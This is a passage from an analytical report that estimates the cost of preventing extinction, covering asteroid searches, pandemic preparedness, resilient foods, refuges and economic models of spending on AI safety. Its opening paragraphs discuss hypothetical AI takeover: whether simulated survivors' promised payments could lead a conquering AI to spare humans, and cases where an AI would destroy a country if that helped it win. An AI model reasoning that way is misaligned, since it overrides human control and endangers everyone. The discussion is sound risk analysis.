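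Soares answered that the survivors' guesses would be spread over a vast number of AIs that never exist, leaving almost nothing for the real ones. He withdrew this argument after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a $100 bet on it. He conceded that the survivors could watch real alien species that were about to build an AI and use those AIs as their sample. If AIs can't tell whether they are in the sample, they should accept the deal. But he thought this amounted to a sale to local aliens, who would more often act on a whim than on an agreement.

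Survivors who could pay might still prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Someone who values the future in proportion to the resources people control would reject the deal, because it gives up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi answers that the deal doesn't need everyone's support. If people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, and he is willing to contribute.

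Several commenters doubted that such a promise would bind anyone. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on comic books. The young AI doesn't need a guarantee. If it thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the simulators would keep the promise, ten promised planets would be worth five, and the threshold would rise from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6.

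Greenblatt thinks Soares's arguments count against the hope of getting a large part of the universe, but don't rule out an AI spending between a trillionth and a millionth of its resources on people. He conservatively guesses that evolved species control 1 percent of all resources and would spend a millionth of that on saving others from being killed. This comes to a hundred-millionth of the total, ten times the billionth at the top of Christiano's range. Soares doubts that they would spend so much on species unlike themselves.

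### When the payment fails

A payment of this size can affect what an AI does once it is secure, but during the takeover even a slightly better chance of winning would outweigh it. Matolcsi accepts this, and says that the prospect of payment might protect Papua New Guinea but would not protect the United States if destroying it helped the AI win. An AI may also be poor at predicting what distant civilizations would do while it is young, which is when sparing people sets it back the most.

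The AI might notice that its world is real. Matolcsi thinks this unlikely, because the simulators could interfere with a simulated AI's senses and even its reasoning, so an AI in the real world could never be sure that its own senses and reasoning were reliable. Soares thinks it would be quite hard to fool a superintelligence. The AI might also refuse to give up a planet it can see in exchange for ten it can't see. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with so little interest in abstract arguments could take over the world, but he admits that some shrewd politicians would never take this argument seriously.

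What the AI values also matters. An AI that cares about its own experiences, counted across all its copies, might be worse off because the simulations exist. Soares says such an AI would regard the proposal as a threat and ignore it. Other AIs might want something the simulators could not ethically provide, such as planets on which to torture people. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute. If an AI loved fox-hunting, for example, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on the condition that it hunt only robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. He accepts that no compromise would be possible with some AIs.

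Other parties could outbid the survivors. An AI in another branch might offer to make paperclips on two of its planets if the AI in this branch made staples on the Earth. An AI that had already won could also run simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans, and it might be able to run far more of them than the survivors could. Matolcsi thinks such an AI would have trouble matching the survivors' offers, because people would give up many planets to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet for another. The survivors lose that advantage if another buyer wants the Earth, or the people on it, as much as humans do.

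## Pricing protection from asteroids, pandemics and famine

Present-day society has far less to spend on survival than an AI civilization would. A millionth of world output is only about $126 million a year. People already pay for some protection against asteroids, pandemics and famine, and budgets show roughly what it costs. Estimates of how much this spending lowers the chance of extinction are much less certain.

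### Asteroids

Astronomers have searched the sky systematically for dangerous asteroids since the mid-1990s. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates that the searches had cost about $70 million by 2013 and about $600 million by the time of writing. Spread over 25 years, the $600 million comes to $24 million a year, or roughly a third of a millionth of world output in that period.

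For this money, astronomers have found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 and estimates that 50 more remain to be found. Newberry thinks astronomers have very probably found every one wider than 10 kilometres, the size most likely to threaten the whole human species.

An asteroid that large hits the Earth in about 1 of every 1.5 million centuries. After the searches found none heading for Earth, the estimated chance of an impact in the next hundred years fell to 1 in 150 million. Newberry assumes that such an impact has at least a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If the chance is exactly 1 percent, the estimated risk of extinction fell from 1 in 150 million to 1 in 15 billion.

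But the telescopes didn't move any asteroids. The estimate fell because the news was good, and if the news had been bad, somebody would still have had to deflect the asteroid or find a way to survive it. Newberry uses a placeholder of 5 percent for the chance that a warning would avert the harm. Before anyone knew what the searches would find, the risk they could be expected to remove was therefore

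(1 / 1.5 million) × (1 / 100) × (1 / 20) = 1 in 3 billion.

Giving the searches credit for the whole fall in the estimate would count detection as prevention and overstate their value about twentyfold.

Newberry makes this error when pricing future searches. For past searches, Newberry estimates the lives saved by multiplying a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide by 1.9 billion expected deaths and by the 5 percent, which leads to a cost of $31,600 per life. The remaining risk from asteroids of this size is about 1 in 120,000, and Newberry assumes that finishing the search would cost $1.2 billion. Newberry puts this at $75,000 per life but leaves out the 5 percent. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, nearly 50 times that of the past searches.

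Even a cost of $1.5 million per life saved is well below the roughly $9 million at which governments commonly value a life, so the optimal share for asteroid detection is higher than what society has spent so far. The extra spending is justified by the deaths it could prevent from smaller impacts, since hardly any extinction risk from asteroids remains.

NASA plans to spend between $300 million and $350 million a year on planetary defence while it builds the NEO Surveyor space telescope, and about $80 million a year after that, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Spending during construction is between 2 and 3 millionths of world output, and most of it is for the telescope. NEO Surveyor is meant to find 90 percent of asteroids wider than 140 metres within 12 years. Congress had wanted 90 percent found by 2020, but astronomers had found only about 45 percent by April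 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

An asteroid of 140 metres could destroy a city, but it wouldn't threaten the species. The Inspector General reports that the telescope's expected cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. That is more than twice what all the earlier searches cost, and the telescope will remove almost none of the risk of extinction. In 2013, another $70 million would have bought far less safety than the first $70 million did.

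Asteroids are still the best example of a very small share being enough. A fraction of a millionth of world output a year was enough to establish that no known asteroid of the most dangerous size will hit the Earth in the next century, but only because none was on its way. NASA demonstrated one method of deflection in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, but a 10-kilometre asteroid has about 360,000 times the volume of a 140-metre one. SpaceNews reports that a National Research Council committee concluded that, with enough warning, four kinds of defence could together deal with every threat except the most energetic objects, which are the ones that could cause extinction.

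Comets are harder to find than asteroids because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them. Newberry thinks the risk of a catastrophic comet impact is about the same as that from the remaining asteroids, but finding comets would cost much more for the same reduction in risk.

### The price of pandemic preparedness

In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost the world $31.1 billion a year. After counting existing and expected funding, they found that at least $10.5 billion in new international money was still needed. The World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025) reports that governments have largely failed to provide it.

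The main international channel is the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and staff. DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile* puts its grants at just over $1.2 billion across three rounds, about a ninth of one year's funding gap. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) reports that the fund had pledges for half of the $2 billion it wanted for the next two years. The United States had pledged two thirds of that money but might not pay.

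Estimates of what is needed have since gone up. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) calls for at least $15 billion a year in international funding, and for every country to spend at least 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its output on preparedness. That national spending would total between $126 billion and $253 billion a year, or four to eight times the 2022 estimate. The two estimates may not cover the same activities, and the panel admits that nobody tracks this spending well.

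| Spending | Amount per year | Millionths of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's search programme for near-Earth objects, 2025 | $41 million | 0.3 |
| All NASA planetary defence, while it builds NEO Surveyor | $300–350 million | 2.4–2.7 |
| Missing international money for pandemics, 2022 estimate | $10.5 billion | 83 |
| Total need for pandemics, 2022 estimate | $31.1 billion | 246 |
| The G20 panel's minimum for all countries | $126–253 billion | 1,000–2,000 |

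Critics think these sums are too large. Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Deal?* that outbreaks seem to be getting more frequent mainly because genetic sequencing and better tests now detect ones that doctors would once have missed. They also point out that forecasts of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics rely heavily on disasters from before antibiotics, such as medieval plague. They worry that preparedness would take money from fighting diseases that are killing people now, such as malaria, on which the world spends about $3.9 billion a year. The Brownstone Institute, an American group that opposed Covid lockdowns, supported their research.

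Their point about detection is good but has little bearing on extinction, because both sides are arguing about average deaths and economic losses. A programme could be a poor way to reduce those and still lower the chance of the worst pandemic, or it could save millions of lives without affecting that chance. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that projects aimed at biological catastrophes get only a small part of health security funding.

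### Extinction by natural and engineered disease

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to estimate directly the cost of reducing extinction risk. They started from a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring human and animal health systems worldwide up to minimum standards and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. They put the cost of a century of this protection at $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, which is about 0.002 percent of today's world output.

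They assumed that this would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because a disease that could kill everyone would probably have been designed to defeat medicine. They then estimated the risk in three ways.

The first estimate came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance that a natural one would. The second estimate started from a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance each year that research on dangerous viruses would cause a pandemic, through accident or misuse. The paper assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, and calls this figure somewhat arbitrary.

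The third estimate extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. If that pattern continued for the largest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large would cause extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million each year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

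The next table compares how much extinction risk each billion dollars removes in these estimates and in the asteroid searches. The asteroid row uses Newberry's 5 percent, and the other rows use the 1 percent.

| Hazard and basis of the estimate | Risk of extinction in a century | Risk removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids, before the searches | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 1.8 billion |
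| Engineered pandemics, survey | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Natural pandemics, survey | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Biological attacks and wars, extrapolation | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 180 million to 1 in 500 million |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 310 million to 1 in 16 billion |

Health systems do better than asteroid searches in every row except at the bottom of the last range. But the pandemic figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and the most favorable one comes from an opinion poll at a conference.

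Millett and Snyder-Beattie express their results as a cost per year of life. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people, extinction would destroy about 10^16 years of life. The survey's 2 percent risk then gives

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = 12.5 cents

for each year of life saved. The least favorable estimate gives about $1,600, which is still cheap. Nearly all of this value belongs to people who have not been born, so a society that cares mostly about the next few generations would get a different answer. With benefits discounted at 5 percent a year, the survey's figures give between $1,300 and $52,000. Rich countries often pay up to $100,000 for a year of life in their own health care, so that would still be worth buying. The other two estimates give between $190,000 and $16 million, which would not be, at least if preventing extinction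 were the only benefit.

Engineered diseases account for most of the risk in the survey. A natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone, because it would have to reach remote populations and kill even the rare people with genetic resistance, and a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often spreads less well. Still, natural epidemics of diseases from Europe killed about 98 percent of the Western Abenaki, a people of northeastern North America. Someone designing a disease could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

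Money for health systems might do only twice as much good against engineered diseases as against natural ones, rather than the 40 times implied by the table. The table applies the pessimistic 1 percent reduction to both kinds, but that figure was chosen because a designer would plan around medicine, and a natural disease has no designer. If better health systems cut the natural risk by 20 percent, as with ordinary pandemics, they would remove 0.01 percentage points of it, compared with 0.02 points of the engineered risk.

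The 2022 estimate of $31.1 billion a year is 12 times the annual cost that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. That spending would cover more than minimum standards, so it may remove more risk. If it doesn't, each billion dollars removes a twelfth as much risk as the table gives for pandemics.

Even if $2.5 billion a year removes 1 percent of the risk, $250 billion a year (about the G20 panel's upper figure of 0.2 percent of world output) would not necessarily remove all of it, because a country can bring its clinics up to a minimum standard only once. Further money would have to go to something else, such as protective equipment or faster vaccines, and each of these needs its own estimate.

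Some useful measures cost far less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has three staff and costs less than $1 million a year, which is under 8 billionths of world output. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million in 2017. They think a stronger norm against biological weapons could greatly reduce the danger from governments, though they don't estimate by how much.

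### Famine after the sky darkens

A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could put enough soot or dust into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Food Without Sun* that in an extreme case, the food now in storage could keep only 10 percent of people alive for five years, but that foods that can be produced without much sunlight could raise that share to as much as 97 percent.

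*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, a 2024 paper that Denkenberger also worked on, models a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot. The paper covers cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses, sugar made from plant fibre, protein from methane-eating bacteria, rationing, and continued trade between countries. Rationing and trade need little money in advance, but they need governments to cooperate after a nuclear war.

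Preparing to produce these foods is cheap because it mostly involves planning and research. A research programme costing $100 million a year would take less than a millionth of world output. Most of the expense would come after the catastrophe, when people would have to build the factories and greenhouses in a hurry, and the plans would be of little use if nobody could carry them out. Storing enough food for everyone would be far more expensive than preparing. Bare subsistence for 8 billion people costs about 4 percent of world output a year, so a five-year supply of everything it includes would cost about a fifth of a year's output. Food alone would cost less, but still trillions of dollars.

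The case for the research is strong if the aim is to save lives. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016), Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues estimate that losing even 10 percent of the world's crops could kill about 500 million people, and that preparing alternate foods would save lives more cheaply than the best measures now available. Denkenberger is both the main researcher on these foods and an advocate for them, so other researchers should check the figures.

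Even if only 10 percent of people survived the extreme case, 800 million would be alive, which is 10,000 times the upper end of Rodriguez's guess at the number of survivors below which extinction becomes more likely than not. Raising survival to 97 percent would save about 7 billion more people, an enormous benefit, but it might hardly change the chance that humanity continues.

A famine could still contribute to extinction indirectly, for example if the survivors fought another war or if darkness lasted much longer than five years. Pricing protection against that requires an estimate of the chance that 800 million survivors would die out. Suppose that a catastrophe this bad has a 1 percent chance of happening in a century, that it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity if it happened, and that preparing new foods halves the second number. The preparations then remove a 1 in 200,000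 chance of extinction. If the second number is 1 in a million instead, they remove a 1 in 200 million chance, even though they save the same number of lives.

In *Long term cost effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) are at least 84 percent confident that investing in these foods does more good over the long term than investing in AI safety. Estimates of this kind usually count a civilization that collapses and never recovers as a loss comparable to extinction. That may be reasonable, but this report doesn't count such a collapse as extinction if people survive. The same caution applies to *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, which defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and so could leave three billion alive.

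### Refuges

Society could protect a few people well enough to restart the species, instead of protecting everyone. The total cost depends mainly on the cost of each person's place. Food is a small part of it. By Turyshev's figures, a thousand people eat about 226 tonnes of dry food a year, so ten years' supply at $2,000 a tonne would cost less than $5 million.

If a sealed refuge cost $1 million per place to build and equip, and $100,000 per place each year to run, a refuge for 1,000 people would cost $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to run. Over a century, the total would be $11 billion, or an average of $110 million a year, slightly less than a millionth of annual world output. Places for all 8 billion people would cost $8 quadrillion to build, more than 60 times what the world produces in a year. The per-place costs are assumptions, and the true costs could easily be several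 times higher.

A refuge would add little protection against famine if hundreds of millions of people were likely to survive anyway. It might help after a 10-kilometre asteroid hit, but the remaining risk of extinction from known kinds of asteroid is about 1 in 15 billion. The main reason to build one would be the risk of an engineered pandemic. Such a pandemic would leave farms, tools and buildings intact, so people leaving the refuge would have a better start than survivors of a nuclear winter.

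In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's analysis, spending $250 billion on health systems removes 1 percent of the risk from disease. An $11 billion refuge would be equally cost-effective if it had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving humanity from a pandemic that killed everyone else. That seems a low standard, but people would need to be living inside before anyone noticed the disease, since it might spread undetected for weeks. New arrivals would have to quarantine for longer than an infection could stay hidden. The group would have to remain sealed in until the disease had died out, and be large enough to sustain itself afterward.

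Each additional refuge would bring a smaller gain. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of saving humanity, two would have a 19 percent chance and ten would have a 65 percent chance. But if all ten used the same faulty air filter, they could fail together, and ten might be no better than one.

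## Setting a budget against extinction by AI

Nobody knows how much money, if any amount, would be enough to stop AI from causing human extinction. A space agency can say what a telescope costs and roughly which asteroids it will find, but AI developers can't price a method of controlling a superintelligence, because none has been proven to work. Economists instead estimate the optimal share of resources to spend, at which the last dollar spent on safety yields a dollar's worth of benefit. They need to know how large the risk is, how much a given sum would reduce it, and how much people would pay for the reduction.

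### The value of a statistical life

Economists know most about what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This isn't the price of a particular person's life, since someone facing certain death would probably give everything they had to avoid it.

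Researchers estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they do, such as buying smoke alarms or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. According to *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the United States' annual output per person, about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of output per person.

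This is the share people would be willing to pay, so it doesn't depend on whether any amount of money could remove the risk. It may be too high, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk that small might not be able to afford $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger.

### Jones's model

To get from willingness to an optimal share, Jones imagines a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The danger comes once, after *T* years, and kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize

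*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption, *V* is the value of the life they will have if they survive, and *β* is a discount for having to wait for it. At the best level of spending,

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) *βV*.

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is what they gain from the fall in risk that the dollar buys.

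The model also needs a rule for how spending reduces risk. Let *δ*₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and *ξ* the fraction of that removable part that one whole year's output would remove. If society spends a share *s* of its output every year for *T* years, the remaining risk is

*δ* = *δ*₀ [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)].

In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1 percent, *φ* and *ξ* are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can then remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. The table gives the optimal share of output to spend each year in Jones's March 2025 draft, with one assumption changed at a time.

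| Assumption | Optimal share of output | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| Less effective spending (*ξ* = 0.2) | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
| More effective spending (*ξ* = 0.8) | 12.5 percent | 0.57 percent |

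The optimal share can fall when spending becomes more effective, because society needs less of it. The share is also lower when spending is very ineffective, because the money achieves little.

Because the true values are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal share averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

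The optimal share is zero when the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones multiplies *ξ* by *T* and by the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 in the baseline case, but it falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective.

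In the model, the best budget against a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies is zero, because there are no cheap and unusually effective measures to start with. The first billion dollars removes almost exactly as much risk as the hundredth, and neither removes much. If a few inexpensive measures were far more effective than the average, they would be worth paying for even at a low risk.

The paper's wording became more cautious during 2025, but its main numbers stayed the same. In the January draft, Jones concluded from a short calculation that spending at least 1.8 percent of output was "likely optimal". In March, he changed this to "could be optimal". He wrote in the drafts that the danger may come over the next decade, and in the published chapter that it may come over the next decade or two. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones still recommends spending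 at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Checking the cost against the benefit

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8 percent of $86,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $136,000. This lowers their risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of what they spend.

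The March draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the optimal share in the baseline case is zero. Spending a whole year's output would cost $86,000 a person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000. By a rough estimate, only about one in six of the simulated cases would then justify any spending.

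The 1.8 percent has the same problem. It is the product of a 1 percent risk, a life worth 180 years of consumption, and an elasticity of 0.01, which means that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, restates this calculation in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). Optimal spending per person is the elasticity times $100,000, so an elasticity of 0.01 gives $1,000. If that has to cover the whole decade, it is $100 a year, or about 0.12 percent of output.

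Jones's recommendation of 1 percent could still be right. At that rate each person pays $8,600 over ten years, which is worth it if their risk of death falls by at least 0.086 percentage points. If the initial risk is 1 percent, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it. Under the baseline assumptions it would remove only a thirtieth, but those assumptions are guesses, and a twelfth is not obviously too much to expect from $3 trillion.

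Jones also uses Covid as a benchmark. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output, mostly because people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. At the same ratio of lost output to mortality risk, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's output, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. This figure is closer to his recommendation than his baseline case is.

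Jones accepts that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the precautions, so the 0.3 percent is closer to the risk that remained than to the risk that the precautions removed. Lashkari adds that people could see both the deaths from Covid and what the precautions involved. He suggests climate change as another comparison, because its trends are easier to predict. The United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of its output on limiting climate change.

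### Counting other people

Jones's typical person cares only about their own survival. If they also give some weight to one future generation, as large as the present one, the optimal share in the baseline case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

An extension of the model adds concern for strangers alive today. In this version, people divide their income among their own consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. Countries' current spending on such aid shows roughly how much they will give up to save a stranger, and preventing extinction would save about 8 billion strangers at once. Adding this concern raises the short calculation's 1.8 percent to 4 percent.

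The argument requires only that countries be consistent, not that anyone become more generous. But governments also give aid to win allies, and a few of their citizens may care much more about aid than the rest do. The extension also starts from Jones's 1.8 percent, so any error in that figure carries over.

### A list of things to buy

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures that the US government could fund, rather than from a formula for how spending reduces risk. The list includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network to monitor water for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

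They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lives are worth

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.

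Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more likely. The calculation is otherwise cautious, since it uses the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate, and does not count foreign lives.

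The analysis gives little direct evidence about AI, however. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, more than 90 percent is for protection against disease and at most $10 billion is for AI. The list as a whole could pass the cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing. For the $10 billion to be worth spending by itself, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Nobody can yet show that a particular research programme meets even this seemingly low standard.

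A budget of $400 billion over ten years is about 0.13 percent of US output a year. Jones's short calculation gives almost the same share, 0.12 percent, when the cost covers the whole decade. The agreement is partly luck, because one figure is for AI alone and the other is mostly for pandemics.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. If the loss of those generations counted as overwhelming, it would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, however little it reduced the risk. They think voters would reject a policy that demanded such sacrifices, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

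### Objections to the estimates

All these results depend on the initial risk, and the evidence for it is mostly opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari lists several reasons for doubt, including overconfidence and the way the questions were framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that many questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley concede that in an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly.

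Jones allows for some of this by using risks far below the survey's, but his result still depends heavily on the risk he assumes. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent in his simulations, the average optimal share rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent.

Using a single probability may also be wrong when nobody knows the odds. Lashkari suggests that society might instead choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. That would usually mean spending more, provided the spending works. He also points out that people learn more about a technology's dangers as it develops, so the best budget for this year may not be the best for the next ten.

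More fundamentally, spending on safety can affect AI development itself. Jones takes the arrival of powerful AI as given and treats safety as a separate purchase. Lashkari replies that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how AI develops. For example, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which could bring powerful systems sooner. Some safety spending might then increase the risk, which can't happen in Jones's model.

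Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that a greater risk of extinction can make people less willing to pay to prevent it. A person who expects to die can still provide for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. People who take the risk seriously therefore have more reason to consume now and less reason to invest in anything that pays off later, including safety.

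For the risks in Jones's baseline case, this effect is small. A 1 percent risk over ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points to the annual discount rate, compared with the roughly 5 percent that economists often use. The effect would be much larger if the risk were several percent a year. It also comes mainly from dangers that people can't prevent. If spending can remove a risk, a larger risk is a reason to spend more, which is why doubling the risk raises Jones's optimal share from 15.8 to 23.2 percent.

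### What society spends now

The best available estimate is that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing extinction risk from AI in 2024, a little under a millionth of world output. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, made the estimate by searching databases of grants, and it appears in DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. An estimate based on grants would miss most of what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computers.

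Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes an earlier spending figure of about $50 million for 2020, and a count of about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. A looser estimate, which accompanies the foreign-aid extension, is that US spending on AI safety is $1 billion to $2 billion a year, with no explanation of what that includes. The difference probably depends on whether "safety" covers only work against extinction or also work to make today's products reliable.

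| Budget | What it counts | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2020 | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI | About $50 million |
| McAleese's estimate for 2024 | Grants to reduce extinction risk from AI, worldwide | Just over $100 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's list | US government money for AI safety and governance | Up to $1 billion |
| Looser recent estimate | AI safety in the United States, undefined | $1–2 billion |
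| 0.12 percent of US output | Jones's short calculation, with the cost spread over ten years | About $33 billion |
| 1 percent of US output | Jones's recommended minimum | More than $310 billion |

Even the reduced version of Jones's estimate is more than 300 times the grants and at least 16 times the looser total, so the case that society spends too little doesn't depend on his larger figures. That case holds only if there is useful work to fund. DT Next notes that Jones doesn't say how society would spend $300 billion a year, and a field that had a few hundred researchers in 2022 could not quickly put that much money to use.

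Some proposals measure safety work as a share of AI development rather than of economic output. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, and a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1 percent of output. Jones's minimum would be roughly the same amount, and a third of AI research budgets would be much less.

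### Large but insufficient, small but enough

The optimal share doesn't show how safe people would be after paying it. Suppose the initial risk is 10 percent and money could remove only a fifth of it, because the rest comes from governments and companies that will build dangerous AI whatever researchers discover. Suppose also that a year's output would remove nine tenths of that fifth. At $10 million a life, and ignoring discounting, Americans should keep spending until the last dollar just pays for itself:

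(1 − 0.9)^*S* × 2.3 × 0.02 × $10 million = $86,000.

Here *S* is the total in years of output, and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The answer is 0.73 years, or 7.3 percent of output a year for ten years, which is about $2.3 trillion a year. Each person pays about $63,000 for a reduction in risk worth $163,000, so the money is well spent. But the risk only falls from 10 percent to 8.4 percent, and no share is sufficient in this case because even unlimited spending could not bring the risk below 8 percent.

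Now suppose that the initial risk is 1 percent, and that all of it comes from one flaw in how developers train AI. Suppose also that a $10 billion research programme would certainly find the solution, and that every developer would adopt it. Spread over ten years, the programme would cost $1 billion a year, or 8 millionths of world output. That share is both sufficient and optimal, since a second programme would have nothing left to fix. Americans alone would be willing to pay up to $33 trillion for the programme, 3,300 times its cost.

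The optimal share stays small even if success is less certain. If each $10 billion cut the remaining risk by 90 percent, the United States should spend about $39 billion in total, or 0.013 percent of its output a year for ten years. The risk would fall to about 1 in 760,000.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Both are consistent with the roughly $100 million in grants being far too little, but their budgets differ by a factor of several hundred.

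### When the cost is lost output

Some of the most effective measures against extinction by AI might hardly appear in a budget. A law banning the most dangerous training methods would need some inspectors, but most of its cost would be the products and income that people went without. The 4 percent of output that Americans gave up during Covid was mostly this kind of cost.

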